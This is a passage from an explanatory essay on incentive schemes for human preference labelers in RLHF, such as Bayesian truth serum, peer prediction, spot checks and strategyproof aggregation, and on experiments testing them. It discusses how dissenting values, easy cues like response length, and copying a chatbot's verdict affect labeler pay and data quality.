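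The proof starts with any dishonest ranking and repeatedly swaps two neighboring responses that the labeler reported in the wrong order. Each swap changes only the score for that pair, and other labelers are more likely to agree with the corrected order, so the swap raises the chance of a high score or leaves it unchanged. The swaps eventually produce the honest ranking.

The researchers ran simulations with 25 labelers and 30 items in which the assumptions held, and honest rankings did better at every threshold. They also tested the method on the SUSHI rankings, which are not guaranteed to fit the model. Honest rankings still scored higher than random, partly shuffled, reversed or fixed ones at most but not all thresholds. As the researchers made more random swaps in one person's ranking, that person's average score fell steadily.

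These tests don't cover people with unusual tastes who report the ranking they believe most people share, which is the lie that would tempt them most. The fixed ranking in the experiment came from outside the data. I would treat the results as good evidence that the score penalizes carelessness, but weak evidence that it protects people who honestly disagree with the majority.

The model does not allow for a labeler whose values reverse the order. Suppose 70 of 100 labelers rank three responses to the pet question from the firmest refusal to the most direct answer, and 30 rank them the opposite way. Scored against one random labeler, an honest dissenter averages −1.24 points but would average +1.24 by copying the majority. The formula treats a sincere reversal as a ranking with every pair wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that if the assumption about order fails, there is at least one situation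 in which no fixed payment of this kind, based only on a labeler's report and another labeler's, makes honesty an equilibrium.

### Easy cues

All of these methods can also reward a group for agreeing on something irrelevant. If a group always clicks the left button, the developer can easily stop this by shuffling the responses separately for each labeler. The Kendall tau paper proves that once labelers can't coordinate on positions or names, honesty pays more than any other strategy, except for everyone reversing their rankings. But labelers can still see which response is longer after shuffling, so they could be rewarded for agreeing on length.

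The table below shows what labelers would earn on average if they all read honestly, and if they all picked the longer response without reading. The chance-corrected and Kendall tau payments use the 72% labeler agreement rate from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and the bonus-penalty payments use the earlier 70% example.

| Payment | Everyone reads honestly | Everyone picks the longer response |
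|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement | +0.22 | +0.50 |
| Bonus-penalty | +0.26 | +0.67 |
| Kendall tau, three responses, one other labeler | +1.32 | +3.00 |

Labelers who judge by length earn more than twice as much, and they save the effort of reading. They don't need to discuss it, because anyone who suspects that the others are judging by length has a reason to do the same.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is unavoidable. In their main example, students grade one another's essays, and can either read an essay carefully or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. The proof covers any method that works with three or more people, pays them based only on their reports, and doesn't require the payer to know in advance how opinions are distributed. Under every such method, there are some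 situations in which everyone would be better off reporting an easy cue such as length.

The method receives only reports, so it can't distinguish reports about quality from reports about length. If careful opinions about quality have exactly the same statistical pattern as reports about length, both earn the same payment, even though careful opinions take more effort. Asking for meta-predictions doesn't help, because labelers can also predict one another's reports about length.

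The theorem shows only that bad outcomes are possible. Many labelers will read the responses because the instructions tell them to. But length is a realistic danger in preference data, where Zhang, Wang and colleagues found verbosity in around 40% of divided comparisons. If labelers drift toward choosing longer responses, the reward model learns to prefer them, and the labelers' high agreement makes the data look good.

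### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to have a trusted person label some of the items. The developer checks each label with a fixed probability and, when it does, pays the labeler according to whether the label matches the trusted one. Otherwise, the labeler gets a fixed payment, whatever they or anyone else answered. Labelers don't know in advance which items the developer will check.

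A developer could also combine the checks with peer prediction, but Gao and colleagues prove that this can require more checks than spot checking alone, even though it uses more information. Their result covers every method they knew of that fits their definition, including output agreement, Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, correlated agreement and robust BTS. They compare the number of checks needed to make honesty a labeler's best choice under plain spot checks with the number needed to make honest reading the best outcome for the whole group under the combined scheme.

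Suppose reading a comparison costs a labeler 4 cents' worth of time. On a checked item, a careful reader earns 30 cents on average and someone who goes by length earns 10, because length matches the trusted label less often. If a check happens with probability $p$, reading is worthwhile when:

$$p \times (30 - 10) \geq 4$$

Checking 20% of items is enough, and it is enough whatever the other labelers do.

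If the developer replaces the fixed payment with chance-corrected agreement, at a dollar per point, a group of honest readers earns 22 cents each on unchecked items, while a group that goes by length earns 50. The checks now have to make up for this difference as well as the effort of reading, so the developer has to check 67% of items before honest reading pays the group better. Raising all the payments tenfold would lower the required share of checks from 20% to 2% under the fixed payment, but only from 67% to 59% under chance-corrected agreement.

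This comparison covers only what each method guarantees. If labelers would read honestly under peer prediction even without a guarantee, a developer may need no trusted labels. The calculation also ignores total payroll. Spot checks also require a trusted label that deserves to be the standard, and a contested question doesn't have one. Paying labelers to match a trusted person's view on disciplining pets would reward them for adopting that person's values. Known-answer questions, a form of spot check, have the same limit.

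### Labelers who ask the same chatbot

A labeler can now paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. If many labelers use the same chatbot, its choice becomes a shared cue. Shuffling doesn't help, because the chatbot's choice is based on the text. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help either. If the chatbot always makes the same choice for a given pair, labelers who follow it earn exactly as much as the group that chooses by length.

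Copying a chatbot's verdict, unlike choosing by length, can pay well even if only one labeler does it. If the chatbot agrees with honest labelers 72% of the time, as often as they agree with one another, a labeler who copies it earns the same +0.22 as an honest labeler and so has no financial reason to read the responses.

Spot checks have a similar weakness, because they encourage reading only if a careful reader matches the trusted labels more often than the cue does. Gao and colleagues point out that if an easy cue matched true quality perfectly, no amount of checking would get people to read carefully, and the developer wouldn't want them to. That is reasonable for arithmetic, where a copied correct answer is still correct. But on a contested question, the developer is paying to learn what people prefer, and even a sensible verdict from a chatbot doesn't provide that.

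Copying can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 labelers would split 70 to 30 for A on the pet comparison, but half of the labelers on each side copy their answer from the same chatbot. If the chatbot's answer is A, the recorded vote is 85 to 15, and half of the dissenting votes are lost. If its answer is B, the vote is 35 to 65, and the majority reverses.

To find out how common this is in a particular group of labelers, a developer could run popular chatbots on the same comparisons and look at the ones where labelers disagree. On easy comparisons everyone agrees with the chatbot, so a match there is weak evidence of copying. A labeler who sides with one chatbot on nearly every disputed comparison either has very similar preferences or is copying it. The developer could then ask that labeler to judge a few new comparisons under supervision, without access to a chatbot, and check whether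 the labeler's choices still match the chatbot's.

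## What the payments do when labelers hold different values

Bayesian truth serum and peer prediction work only if a labeler's own preference changes what they expect other people to choose, which may not happen on contested questions. For example, people who object to hitting dogs often know that a sizable minority disagrees, and the minority often knows this too. Prelec's warnings about splits that are already public and about people who give the same answer for different reasons therefore matter most on such questions.

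### When everybody already knows the split

In the earlier group where either 60% or 80% of people prefer A, a labeler who prefers B scores about 0.11 points more by answering honestly than by lying. If the group knows more and is sure the share is either 69% or 71%, that gain falls to about 0.001 points. At the earlier rate of $15 per point, the gain drops from about $1.60 to about 2 cents.

Changing the payment formula can't fix this. If everybody knows that 30% of labelers prefer B, a labeler who prefers A and one who prefers B expect the same labels from everyone else. Under any payment based on labelers' reports, the expected payment for each option is therefore the same for both labelers, so the formula can't pay one of them more for choosing A and the other more for choosing B. At best, A and B have the same expected payment, and neither labeler expects to lose money by answering honestly.

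### Prelec's art exhibition

Prelec illustrated the other problem with an imaginary survey of visitors to an art exhibition. The work is either original or derivative, and all the visitors start out thinking there is a 25% chance it is original. A quarter of them are experts, who like original work 70% of the time and derivative work 10% of the time. The rest are laymen, who like original work 10% of the time and derivative work 20% of the time.

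Visitors taking the short survey report only whether they liked the exhibition. In the long survey they also report whether they are experts, which makes four possible answers. The table gives the expected information score for each kind of visitor, converted to natural logarithms.

| Visitor | Short survey, honest | Short survey, lying | Long survey, honest | Long survey, best lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
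| Expert who liked it | +0.133 | −0.039 | +0.399 | +0.046 |
| Expert who disliked it | +0.012 | −0.059 | +0.066 | +0.058 |
| Layman who liked it | −0.046 | +0.008 | +0.031 | +0.023 |
| Layman who disliked it | −0.003 | −0.004 | +0.001 | −0.051 |

In the short survey, laymen who liked the exhibition score higher by saying they disliked it. Laymen like derivative work more often than original work, so a layman who likes the exhibition lowers his estimate of the chance that it is original from 25% to 14%. But 17.5% of all visitors like derivative work, compared with 25% for original work, so he expects "liked it" to be less common than the other visitors predict.

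These laymen make up about two-thirds of the people who like the exhibition. If the work is derivative and all of them lie, the recorded share of likes falls from 17.5% to 2.5%.

The long survey restores honest answers because it treats "an expert liked it" and "a layman liked it" as separate answers. A layman who liked the work now has good reason to think other laymen liked it too.

Some peer prediction methods allow people to draw different conclusions from the same opinion. In *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), labelers start from a common prior but may update their beliefs in different ways that the payer doesn't know. This would cover many cases where people choose B for different reasons. It wouldn't help the layman who liked the exhibition, though, because the method works only if people expect more agreement with an opinion once they hold it themselves. Before he saw the exhibition, he expected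 19.4% of visitors to like it, and afterward he expected only 18.6%.

### An equivalent question for moral and political labels

The extra question has to separate people who click the same button but have different expectations about how others will answer. On a moral question, the developer can't simply ask who is an expert. For the pet comparison, the extra question could ask for the main reason for the choice, such as experience with working dogs or a dislike of refusals. For a political comparison, it might ask about party, religion or region.

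A developer could test several candidate extra questions in a pilot. For each question, the developer would divide the labelers who chose B by their answer and check whether people in the same subgroup make similar predictions about others. The best question leaves the least variation in these predictions within subgroups.

The extra question has drawbacks. With two responses and three possible reasons, labelers have to predict six shares for every comparison. Some subgroups will also be tiny. In Prelec's long survey, only 2.5% of visitors are experts who like a derivative exhibition, which is two or three people in a group of 100. The reward for honesty can also be small. The layman who liked the exhibition earns only 0.008 points more by answering honestly than by telling his best lie, or about 13 cents at $15 per point.

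### Two value groups that disagree on every comparison

A developer can learn more from many comparisons than from one. Suppose each comparison pairs a refusal with a response that complies, 70% of labelers hold one set of values and 30% hold another, and the two groups disagree on every comparison. The majority prefers the refusal in half of the comparisons and the complying response in the other half, and nobody can tell which it prefers without reading the comparison. Everyone in both groups reads carefully and answers honestly, but one additional labeler answers by flipping a coin.

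A *mutual-information payment* rewards a labeler according to how much their choices help to predict another labeler's choices. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) describes hospitals that label medical images and receive the mutual information between their own labels and another hospital's. When both answers are equally common and two labelers match on a share $m$ of comparisons, the payment is:

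$$I = 1 + m \log_2 m + (1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

A labeler's payment per comparison ranges from 0 bits, when their choices reveal nothing about the other person's, to 1 bit, when they always reveal the other person's choice. The formula gives the same payment for match rates of 70% and 30%.

| Payment | Honest majority member | Honest dissenter | Coin flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
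| Chance-corrected agreement | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Mutual information, random peers | 0.12 bits | 0.12 bits | 0 |
| Mutual information, same pair throughout | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Payment for agreement gives the coin flipper more than the careful dissenter, even after subtracting chance agreement. The bonus-penalty payment has the same problem. In the earlier example where the better response wins 70% of the time, an honest majority member would now earn 0.10 and an honest dissenter would lose 0.10.

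The mutual-information payment separates dissent from carelessness because a dissenter's choice helps predict the next labeler's choice. When a dissenter clicks the refusal, the developer can predict that the next labeler will choose the other response and be right 70% of the time. The coin flipper's choice doesn't improve the prediction.

If the groups are the same size, the payments stop working with random peers. Every labeler, including the careful readers, matches a random peer half the time and earns 0 bits. The developer can solve this by following the same two labelers across many comparisons. Two members of the same group always match and two members of opposing groups never do, so both kinds of pair earn 1 bit. A labeler who flips a coin still matches any partner about half the time and earns nothing.

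### Why the dissenter still has no strict reason to be honest

A dissenter who always copies the majority's view matches 70% of random peers and also earns 0.12 bits. The payment removes the penalty for dissent, but dissenters earn nothing extra by revealing what they think. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* explains that lying is a way of processing an honest answer, and processing can't add information. Reversing every answer pays the same as honesty, as it does with Bayesian truth serum.

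Dissenters who hide their disagreement only some of the time earn less. Giving the majority's answer on a random quarter of comparisons earns a dissenter 0.03 bits, and doing so on half earns nothing. Consistent lying takes as much reading as honesty, so a dissenter with no other motive might as well be honest.

### Assumptions behind the example

**Consistent labelers.** If everyone makes mistakes on 10% of comparisons, the payment with random peers falls from 0.12 to 0.05 bits for both groups.

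The assumption that the groups disagree on every comparison matters most. If they instead agree on two-sevenths of the comparisons, a dissenter matches random peers exactly half the time and earns nothing, like the coin flipper. Following the same pairs fixes this too, and gives the dissenter about 0.40 bits on average. The majority member gets 0.74 because more of their partners share their values.

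A dissenter who always prefers the complying response gives the same labels as someone who always clicks it without reading. Both earn nothing if the developer records which kind of response each labeler chose, but both can earn the full payment if the developer records only arbitrary names such as "response 1" and "response 2". The batch therefore needs comparisons on which each group sometimes prefers the refusal and sometimes doesn't.

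A developer using random peers and the usual 5% significance level needs about 60 comparisons to have a 90% chance of telling the dissenter from a coin flipper. With 10% mistakes, the developer needs about 160. In small samples, a coin flipper can seem informative by luck. Over 20 comparisons, about one coin flipper in 20 would appear to earn more than the dissenter's 0.12 bits.

One kind of mistake goes undetected even when all these conditions hold. A labeler who misunderstands the form and always marks the *worse* response still gives perfectly informative labels. If that labeler shares the majority's values, their labels look exactly like a dissenter's.

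### Learning which labelers go together

Most peer prediction methods assume that labelers are interchangeable. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Radanovic and Faltings had shown that if labelers differ and report only their answers, no method can give all of them a strict incentive to be honest unless the payer knows how their opinions are distributed. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimate those distributions from labelers' answers to many items.

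The method extends correlated agreement by deciding separately for each combination of groups which pairs of answers count as a match. Identical answers match when two labelers belong to the same group, and opposite answers match when they belong to opposing groups.

One of their examples has four people in two camps, who usually agree within a camp and disagree across camps. If they were paid a dollar per point of plain chance-corrected agreement, each would lose about 3 cents per item by answering honestly. When the method counts opposite answers across camps as matches, each earns about 23 cents. In the 70 to 30 example above, both value groups would earn 50 cents and the coin flipper nothing.

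The developer has to learn who belongs in which group. Estimating a separate pattern for every pair of labelers takes far too much data, since 500 labelers form almost 125,000 pairs. With five groups, there are only 15 combinations to estimate. The clustering method takes the labelers one at a time:

1. Pick someone already in a group, and a third labeler who has answered many of the same items as both that person and the new labeler.
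2. Measure how the new labeler's answers relate to the third labeler's, and do the same for the existing member.
3. If the two patterns are close enough, put the new labeler in that group. If no group fits, start a new one.

All labelers can answer one shared set of items, or two reference labelers can answer every item while everyone else answers some of them. Ordinary preference datasets, with a few labelers on each comparison, often lack this overlap.

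Agarwal and colleagues tested the clustering on eight existing datasets, with between 10 and 766 labelers each. When the number of groups was 15% of the number of labelers, the most an average labeler could gain by lying was less than 20% of their expected pay. This is encouraging, but with 766 labelers it means about 115 groups. The test also measured only the error from grouping people who aren't exactly alike, because the datasets had too little overlap to measure the error from estimating each group's patterns. The labelers in these datasets also weren't responding to the payments.

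The datasets are also a poor stand-in for contested questions. The tasks included identifying dog breeds, spotting ducks and judging whether a website infringed copyright, and every dataset came with reference answers. The labelers probably differed more in skill and strictness than in values. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that when there are only two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's simpler payment will probably work under most reasonable kinds of difference between people. That seems right for differences in skill, but the payment fails for the opposing camps in their own example.

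### Who defines the groups

A simpler approach is to pay each labeler for matching others in the same group. In the 70 to 30 example, honest dissenters would then match one another every time. The developer could group labelers by demographics, stated values or past answers, but each choice has problems.

People in the same demographic group may not share values. If a developer groups labelers by country and each country splits 70 to 30, the minority in each country is no better off than before. Grouping labelers by their stated values fits better, but they may choose whichever group they expect to pay more. Grouping by past answers avoids both problems, though it may also put together labelers who use the same chatbot or always prefer the longer response. Agarwal and colleagues describe a "contrarian" group of students who give good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones. Their method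 can pay these students for being predictable, but a developer still has to find out why they grade this way.

Paying for agreement within a group also creates a new majority to conform to. Suppose 24 of the 30 dissenters prefer B on some comparison and six prefer A. Those six now earn more by choosing B, the answer expected from their group. Over time, the data could make both groups look more uniform than they are.

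Not telling labelers whom they will be compared with helps prevent them from coordinating their answers. Agarwal and colleagues require that, as far as a labeler knows, every other labeler is equally likely to be the one they are compared with. If labelers know that the developer will compare them only with their own camp, the camp can agree on its answers in advance. Comparing labelers across camps and scoring opposite answers as matches avoids this, but is much harder to explain to them.

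### Labelers who want to change the model

*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) pointed out that payment schemes of this kind generally assume labelers care only about the money. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 methods, Lehmann (2025) notes that people who care about the final decision need different methods.

Labelers often care how the model will respond to contested questions. In the earlier chance-corrected example, a labeler who prefers the complying response earns 10 cents on average by saying so and loses 10 cents on average by lying. That is a difference of 20 cents per comparison, so someone who lies on 50 comparisons about animals gives up $10. An animal rights campaigner or a dog trainer might pay that to change what a widely used chatbot tells people about pets.

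Whether it is improper for labelers to care about the outcome depends on the role the developer gives them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' preferences to new cases (extension), providing evidence about some question (evidence), and having a say of their own in how the system behaves (authority). Labelers in the extension role are doing the job wrong if they follow their own values instead of the designers'. In the authority role, the developer wants labelers to express their own values, but they can still distort the result by exaggerating.

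### How exaggeration pays

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one way labelers can sway a reward model by misreporting their preferences. When a developer pools comparisons from people with different values, the reward model behaves much like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point each time a labeler ranks it above another response. Suppose five labelers consider a refusal, a direct answer and a cautious answer. Three of them rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer last. The other two rank the refusal first, the cautious answer second and the direct answer last. The cautious answer beats the refusal 8 to 7. If the two labelers who prefer the refusal pretend that the cautious answer is the worst, the refusal wins 7 to 6.

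*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers. Applied to responses, the example has one labeler who cares only about accuracy and another who cares only about warmth. The developer chooses between a balanced model, which scores 0.5 on both qualities, and a model that scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, the developer chooses the balanced model because its total is higher. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth, the balanced model's apparent total drops to 0.5, and the developer chooses the accurate model. The first labeler's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

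Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can almost completely ruin the result of an existing training method. They also prove a limit on *strategyproof* methods, in which no labeler can ever gain by lying, whatever the others do. Without further assumptions, any such method with $k$ labelers can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the highest possible total benefit. The proof uses the classic voting result that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

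Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a milder conclusion about ordinary pooled training. They show it has the same average effect on people as drawing a random labeler for each question and following that person's choice. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, nobody gains by lying, because each label counts once however strongly the labeler feels. But real choices are noisy, so a labeler who mildly prefers refusals, and would honestly choose them 60% of the time, gains influence by choosing them every time.

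The two papers differ because they model the last step of training differently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the developer picks whatever maximizes the total estimated benefit, so a small exaggeration can change the entire result. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that reproduces the split in opinion, giving one response 70% of the time and the other 30%. A developer who trains the model strongly toward the highest-scoring response is closer to the first case and should worry more about manipulation.

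### Limiting what a strategic labeler can gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a defense that needs no payments. The developer estimates a separate reward model for each labeler, takes the median weight that labelers give to each quality, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. If five labelers give warmth weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, and it remains 3 if the labeler who gave 10 claims 100 instead. Under some assumptions about the available models, labelers can gain less by lying as each of them provides more labels.

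But the median gives dissenters little influence. If 70% of labelers want directness and 30% don't, the median is a weight that someone in the majority chose, no matter how strongly the minority feels. The dissenters have no reason to lie because nothing they report would change the result much.

Voting on each question separately is another option. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategyproof in their model if more votes for a response can never hurt it and labelers can't report how strongly they feel. This gives developers a reason not to count "much better" for more than "slightly better" on contested questions, because labelers can exaggerate the difference. But voting also ignores real differences in how strongly people feel, so it can produce a very poor result when a response that most people slightly prefer would badly hurt a few.

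That worst case didn't arise in the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Choosing a random person's preference lost only a limited share of the best achievable total. Still, in the chatbot data, with 2,387 labelers, some people did worse than they would have with responses picked at random. Setting a minimum benefit for everyone can prevent this, though it lowers the average somewhat. But it also gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum, so labelers would again have a reason to exaggerate how much a response hurts them.

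When the truth can be checked later, a developer can use influence as the reward. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give labelers more weight in later rounds if their earlier reports were accurate, and prove that honesty is then the best strategy. Their examples include traffic reports, which a navigation company can later check against road sensors. The pet comparison has no answer that can be checked later. If the developer used the majority's answer instead, honest dissenters would lose influence with every round, and campaigners could keep theirs by agreeing with the majority on everything except the issue they care about.

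## What happened when the methods were tried

The proofs assume that people understand how the payment works, or at least trust that honest answers earn more. In most experiments on Bayesian truth serum, the researchers didn't explain the payment. They told people that scientists at MIT had developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, that it would score their answers, and that the top scorers would get a bonus. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it doesn't matter whether the researchers ever compute a score, as long as people believe them.

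These experiments therefore test the combined effect of a claim about truth detection, a possible bonus, and usually a request to predict other people's answers. The combination worked fairly well when people had an obvious reason to lie, but it has done worse on opinions, which are closer to preference labels.

### Made-up names

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, showed people a list of names and terms and asked which ones they recognized. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognize one was exaggerating, careless or thinking of something else.

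The first experiment had 133 people at two universities and 72 items. In the BTS groups, the top third of scorers earned $25. In the other groups, the researchers asked for honest answers and paid $25 to a random third. Some people also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, which gave them a reason to lie. The second experiment had 117 students and 60 items. People in the BTS groups earned money for each answer according to its information score and saw the payment immediately. The reward for claiming to recognize an item rose to 25 cents.

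| Invented items people claimed to recognize | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay plus a reward for claiming | BTS | BTS plus a reward for claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

BTS reduced false claims but had little effect on claims about real items. People recognized 54% to 58% of the real items, except when their only incentive was the reward for claiming to recognize them. In the first experiment, people in the BTS groups also spent about 55 seconds longer on the survey. This suggests they took more care, but Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of greater care from that of a weaker wish to look knowledgeable.

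Honest mistakes persisted under BTS. In the second experiment, 54% of the BTS group claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to know the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Neither exists, but both closely resemble real things, and BTS gives people no reason to withdraw an answer they believe.

The scores also depended on how honest everyone else was. When Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people in the first experiment who were rewarded only for claiming to recognize items, saying they recognized an invented item scored higher than saying they didn't. Prelec's guarantee doesn't cover such a group, because everyone in it had a reason to lie.

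The second experiment gives limited support for using total scores to find careless labelers. People with higher totals claimed to recognize fewer invented items (a correlation of −0.60), and the three people with the lowest totals gave some implausible answers. One recognized an obscure rum but not Jim Beam. However, the correlation arises partly because false claims lower the total. It also comes from questions on which the unusual answer is usually wrong, whereas on the pet comparison the unusual answer may be sincere.

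### Oaths and donations

In another experiment, 70 people took the same kind of test for a reward of 15 cents per item they claimed to recognize. Those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, while the BTS group claimed 21%. The comparison favors BTS, since the oath signers lost no money by exaggerating.

The final experiment is closer to a preference question. Weaver and Prelec asked 114 people to vote on whether everyone in their group should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding BTS to the hypothetical vote brought support down to 47%, or 50% among people who had practiced with BTS scores beforehand.

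This is good evidence that BTS can make people report their preferences more honestly, because the binding vote provides a benchmark. But each group had fewer than 30 people on average, so the margin of error on each percentage is about 18 points. A similar study by Barrage and Lee (2010), which Lehmann summarizes, found a smaller effect. Support was 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% with BTS. The improvement appeared only among women and people without experience with such studies, which is discouraging for developers whose labelers do this work every day.

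### Coins, dice and prices

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues ran the largest experiments, reported in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked 3,854 people on Mechanical Turk to flip a coin five times in private, and paid them a cent for each heads they reported. They also told about half of these people that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would get 50 cents.

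Honest reports would be about 50% tails. The group on ordinary pay reported 43% and the BTS group 47%. Those figures would match people reporting 14% of their tails as heads under ordinary pay and 6% under BTS.

Prelec's theorem doesn't explain the improvement. BTS can't reward honesty when everybody already knows the split, as they do for a fair coin. The extra cent favored lying, so the BTS group must have been responding to something else, most likely the warning about the algorithm.

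In the second experiment, 3,007 people rolled dice and earned a cent per point. BTS again made the reports more honest, though people still exaggerated. One BTS group could see the current information score of every option while choosing, but its reports were not significantly more honest than those of the BTS group that saw no scores.

The third experiment asked 1,904 people to name their own fee, from 10 cents to $1, for answering 20 questions about state capitals. Fewer people asked for the full dollar under BTS. Among those who could see which fees scored well, more asked for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues suggest that BTS had revealed a group willing to work for that amount, but these people may have been following the scores. Nobody knows what an honest set of fees would look like, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

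In all three experiments, everyone was tempted to lie in the same direction. The most important case for contested questions is when people have opposing motives, and Frank and colleagues say that BTS still needs testing there. Their example is Democrats and Republicans answering a question about a polarizing issue.

### Studies of misconduct, content quality and health

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used BTS to estimate how common questionable research practices are in psychology. Because the true rate is unknown, their survey can't show directly whether BTS made answers more honest. Researchers usually treat more admissions as a sign of honesty, which is reasonable when people have a motive to hide misconduct and little motive to invent it. This check doesn't work for preference labels, because people aren't reluctant to admit preferring either response.

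In a task closer to labelers' work, Shaw and colleagues (2011) compared several ways of paying ordinary people to judge the quality of online content. According to Lehmann, promising to reward truth produced more accurate judgments than paying by a formula that directly rewards accuracy. This is a favorable result for factual labeling, but contested questions have no correct answer against which to measure accuracy.

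Baillon and colleagues (2022) asked people about their health, well-being and language skills. BTS made no difference to the answers. Preselecting one of the options made people on ordinary pay choose it more often, and this effect was slightly smaller for people paid under BTS. BTS seems to have reduced carelessness a little.

### Two studies with plans fixed in advance

Neither of two later studies of BTS found the benefit it tested for. Both were registered reports, meaning that reviewers approved the method before the researchers collected any data. This makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterward.

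Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), tried to repeat an earlier result. Schoenegger had found in 2021 that BTS changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on topics such as whether torture is ever permissible and whether a person is morally responsible for an action. The new study asked 706 people in the UK the same questions and divided them into four groups:

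- The ordinary group received £1.15.
- The extra-money group could also earn £1 by finishing in the top third on an unexplained "quality score".
- The prediction group predicted other people's answers to each question as they answered it, with no bonus.
- The BTS group made the same predictions, read the claim about truth detection, and could earn £1 by finishing in the top third.

The ordinary and extra-money groups also made predictions, but only after answering all seven questions. This kept the surveys similar in length without letting the predictions affect the answers.

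| Comparison | Questions with a significant difference, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| BTS and ordinary pay | 0 |
| Extra money and ordinary pay | 0 |
| Predictions and ordinary pay | 1 |
| BTS and extra money | 2 |
| BTS and predictions | 1 |
| Predictions and extra money | 2 |

The few differences in the table are weak evidence because the test behind them treats one group's answers as an exact standard, ignoring chance variation in that group. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used tests that allow for chance variation in both groups, no two groups differed significantly on any question.

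The study doesn't rule out an effect of BTS. *Reassessing the use of the Bayesian Truth Serum as an incentive-compatible design* (Ostojic, 2022) relays a criticism from the statistical reviewer, Zoltan Dienes, that the sample was too small to reliably detect the effect observed. The researchers had planned for an average effect of 0.10 on a standard scale and observed about 0.09, so they reserve judgment on whether researchers should use BTS. Even a clear effect would have shown only that the answers changed, since nobody knows what the honest answers were.

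In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They assumed that people hide such opinions and predicted that BTS would increase agreement, but it had a clear effect in the opposite direction. One BTS group received half of its possible bonus partway through, to show that the researchers really paid. Everyone, including the group on ordinary pay, predicted other people's answers.

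On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 with ordinary pay, 23.1 with BTS, and 22.9 with BTS and the early payment. The drop was 0.36 standard deviations, which is small to moderate.

Neville and Williams offer two explanations. People who heard that an algorithm would judge their answers may have given more respectable ones. If labelers reacted the same way, BTS would suppress the dissent it is supposed to protect. Or the researchers may have misjudged which answers people find embarrassing. In a fairly young sample, agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may be the easy answer, and disagreeing may take more thought.

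The details fit neither explanation very well. Only four of the ten statements showed a significant change, and one of those moved in the predicted direction. On the statement about younger workers, the difference in median answers corresponds to an association of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would be surprising if a paragraph of instructions changed one opinion that much but had little effect on most of the others. Less random clicking doesn't explain the results well either, because it should have affected all ten statements. It would be worth checking the answers to those four statements for a coding error before relying on this result.

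### The money, the claim or the predictions

The experiments can be compared by what differed between their groups.

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues, higher flat pay | Money | No increase in honesty |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen, extra money | Money and a "quality score" | No significant change |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen, predictions | Predicting others while answering | One change in seven, none on the stricter tests |
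| Frank and colleagues, BTS with hidden scores | Truth claim and bonus | More honest coin and dice reports |
| Neville and Williams | Truth claim and bonus | Less agreement with undesirable statements |
| Frank and colleagues, visible scores for dice | Seeing the scores | No significant further improvement in reported rolls |
| Weaver and Prelec, unexplained payments | Payments based on scores, without a truth claim | Fewer false claims as the survey went on |

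Money alone seems to do little. Asking people to predict others' answers might matter, because it makes them think about other views, but there is little evidence for this. The best explanation for most of the favorable results is that people were told truthful answers could be detected and were offered a bonus for giving them.

The last row of the table is the main evidence that the BTS formula itself can change behavior. Weaver and Prelec gave 27 people the recognition test without asking them to be honest or to make predictions. They told them only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. After each answer, participants saw a payment based on the information scores from the second experiment. Over the whole test, they claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the earlier group on ordinary pay and 13% for the earlier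 BTS group. In the last quarter, their rate was the lowest of the three, although the difference from the BTS group was not significant.

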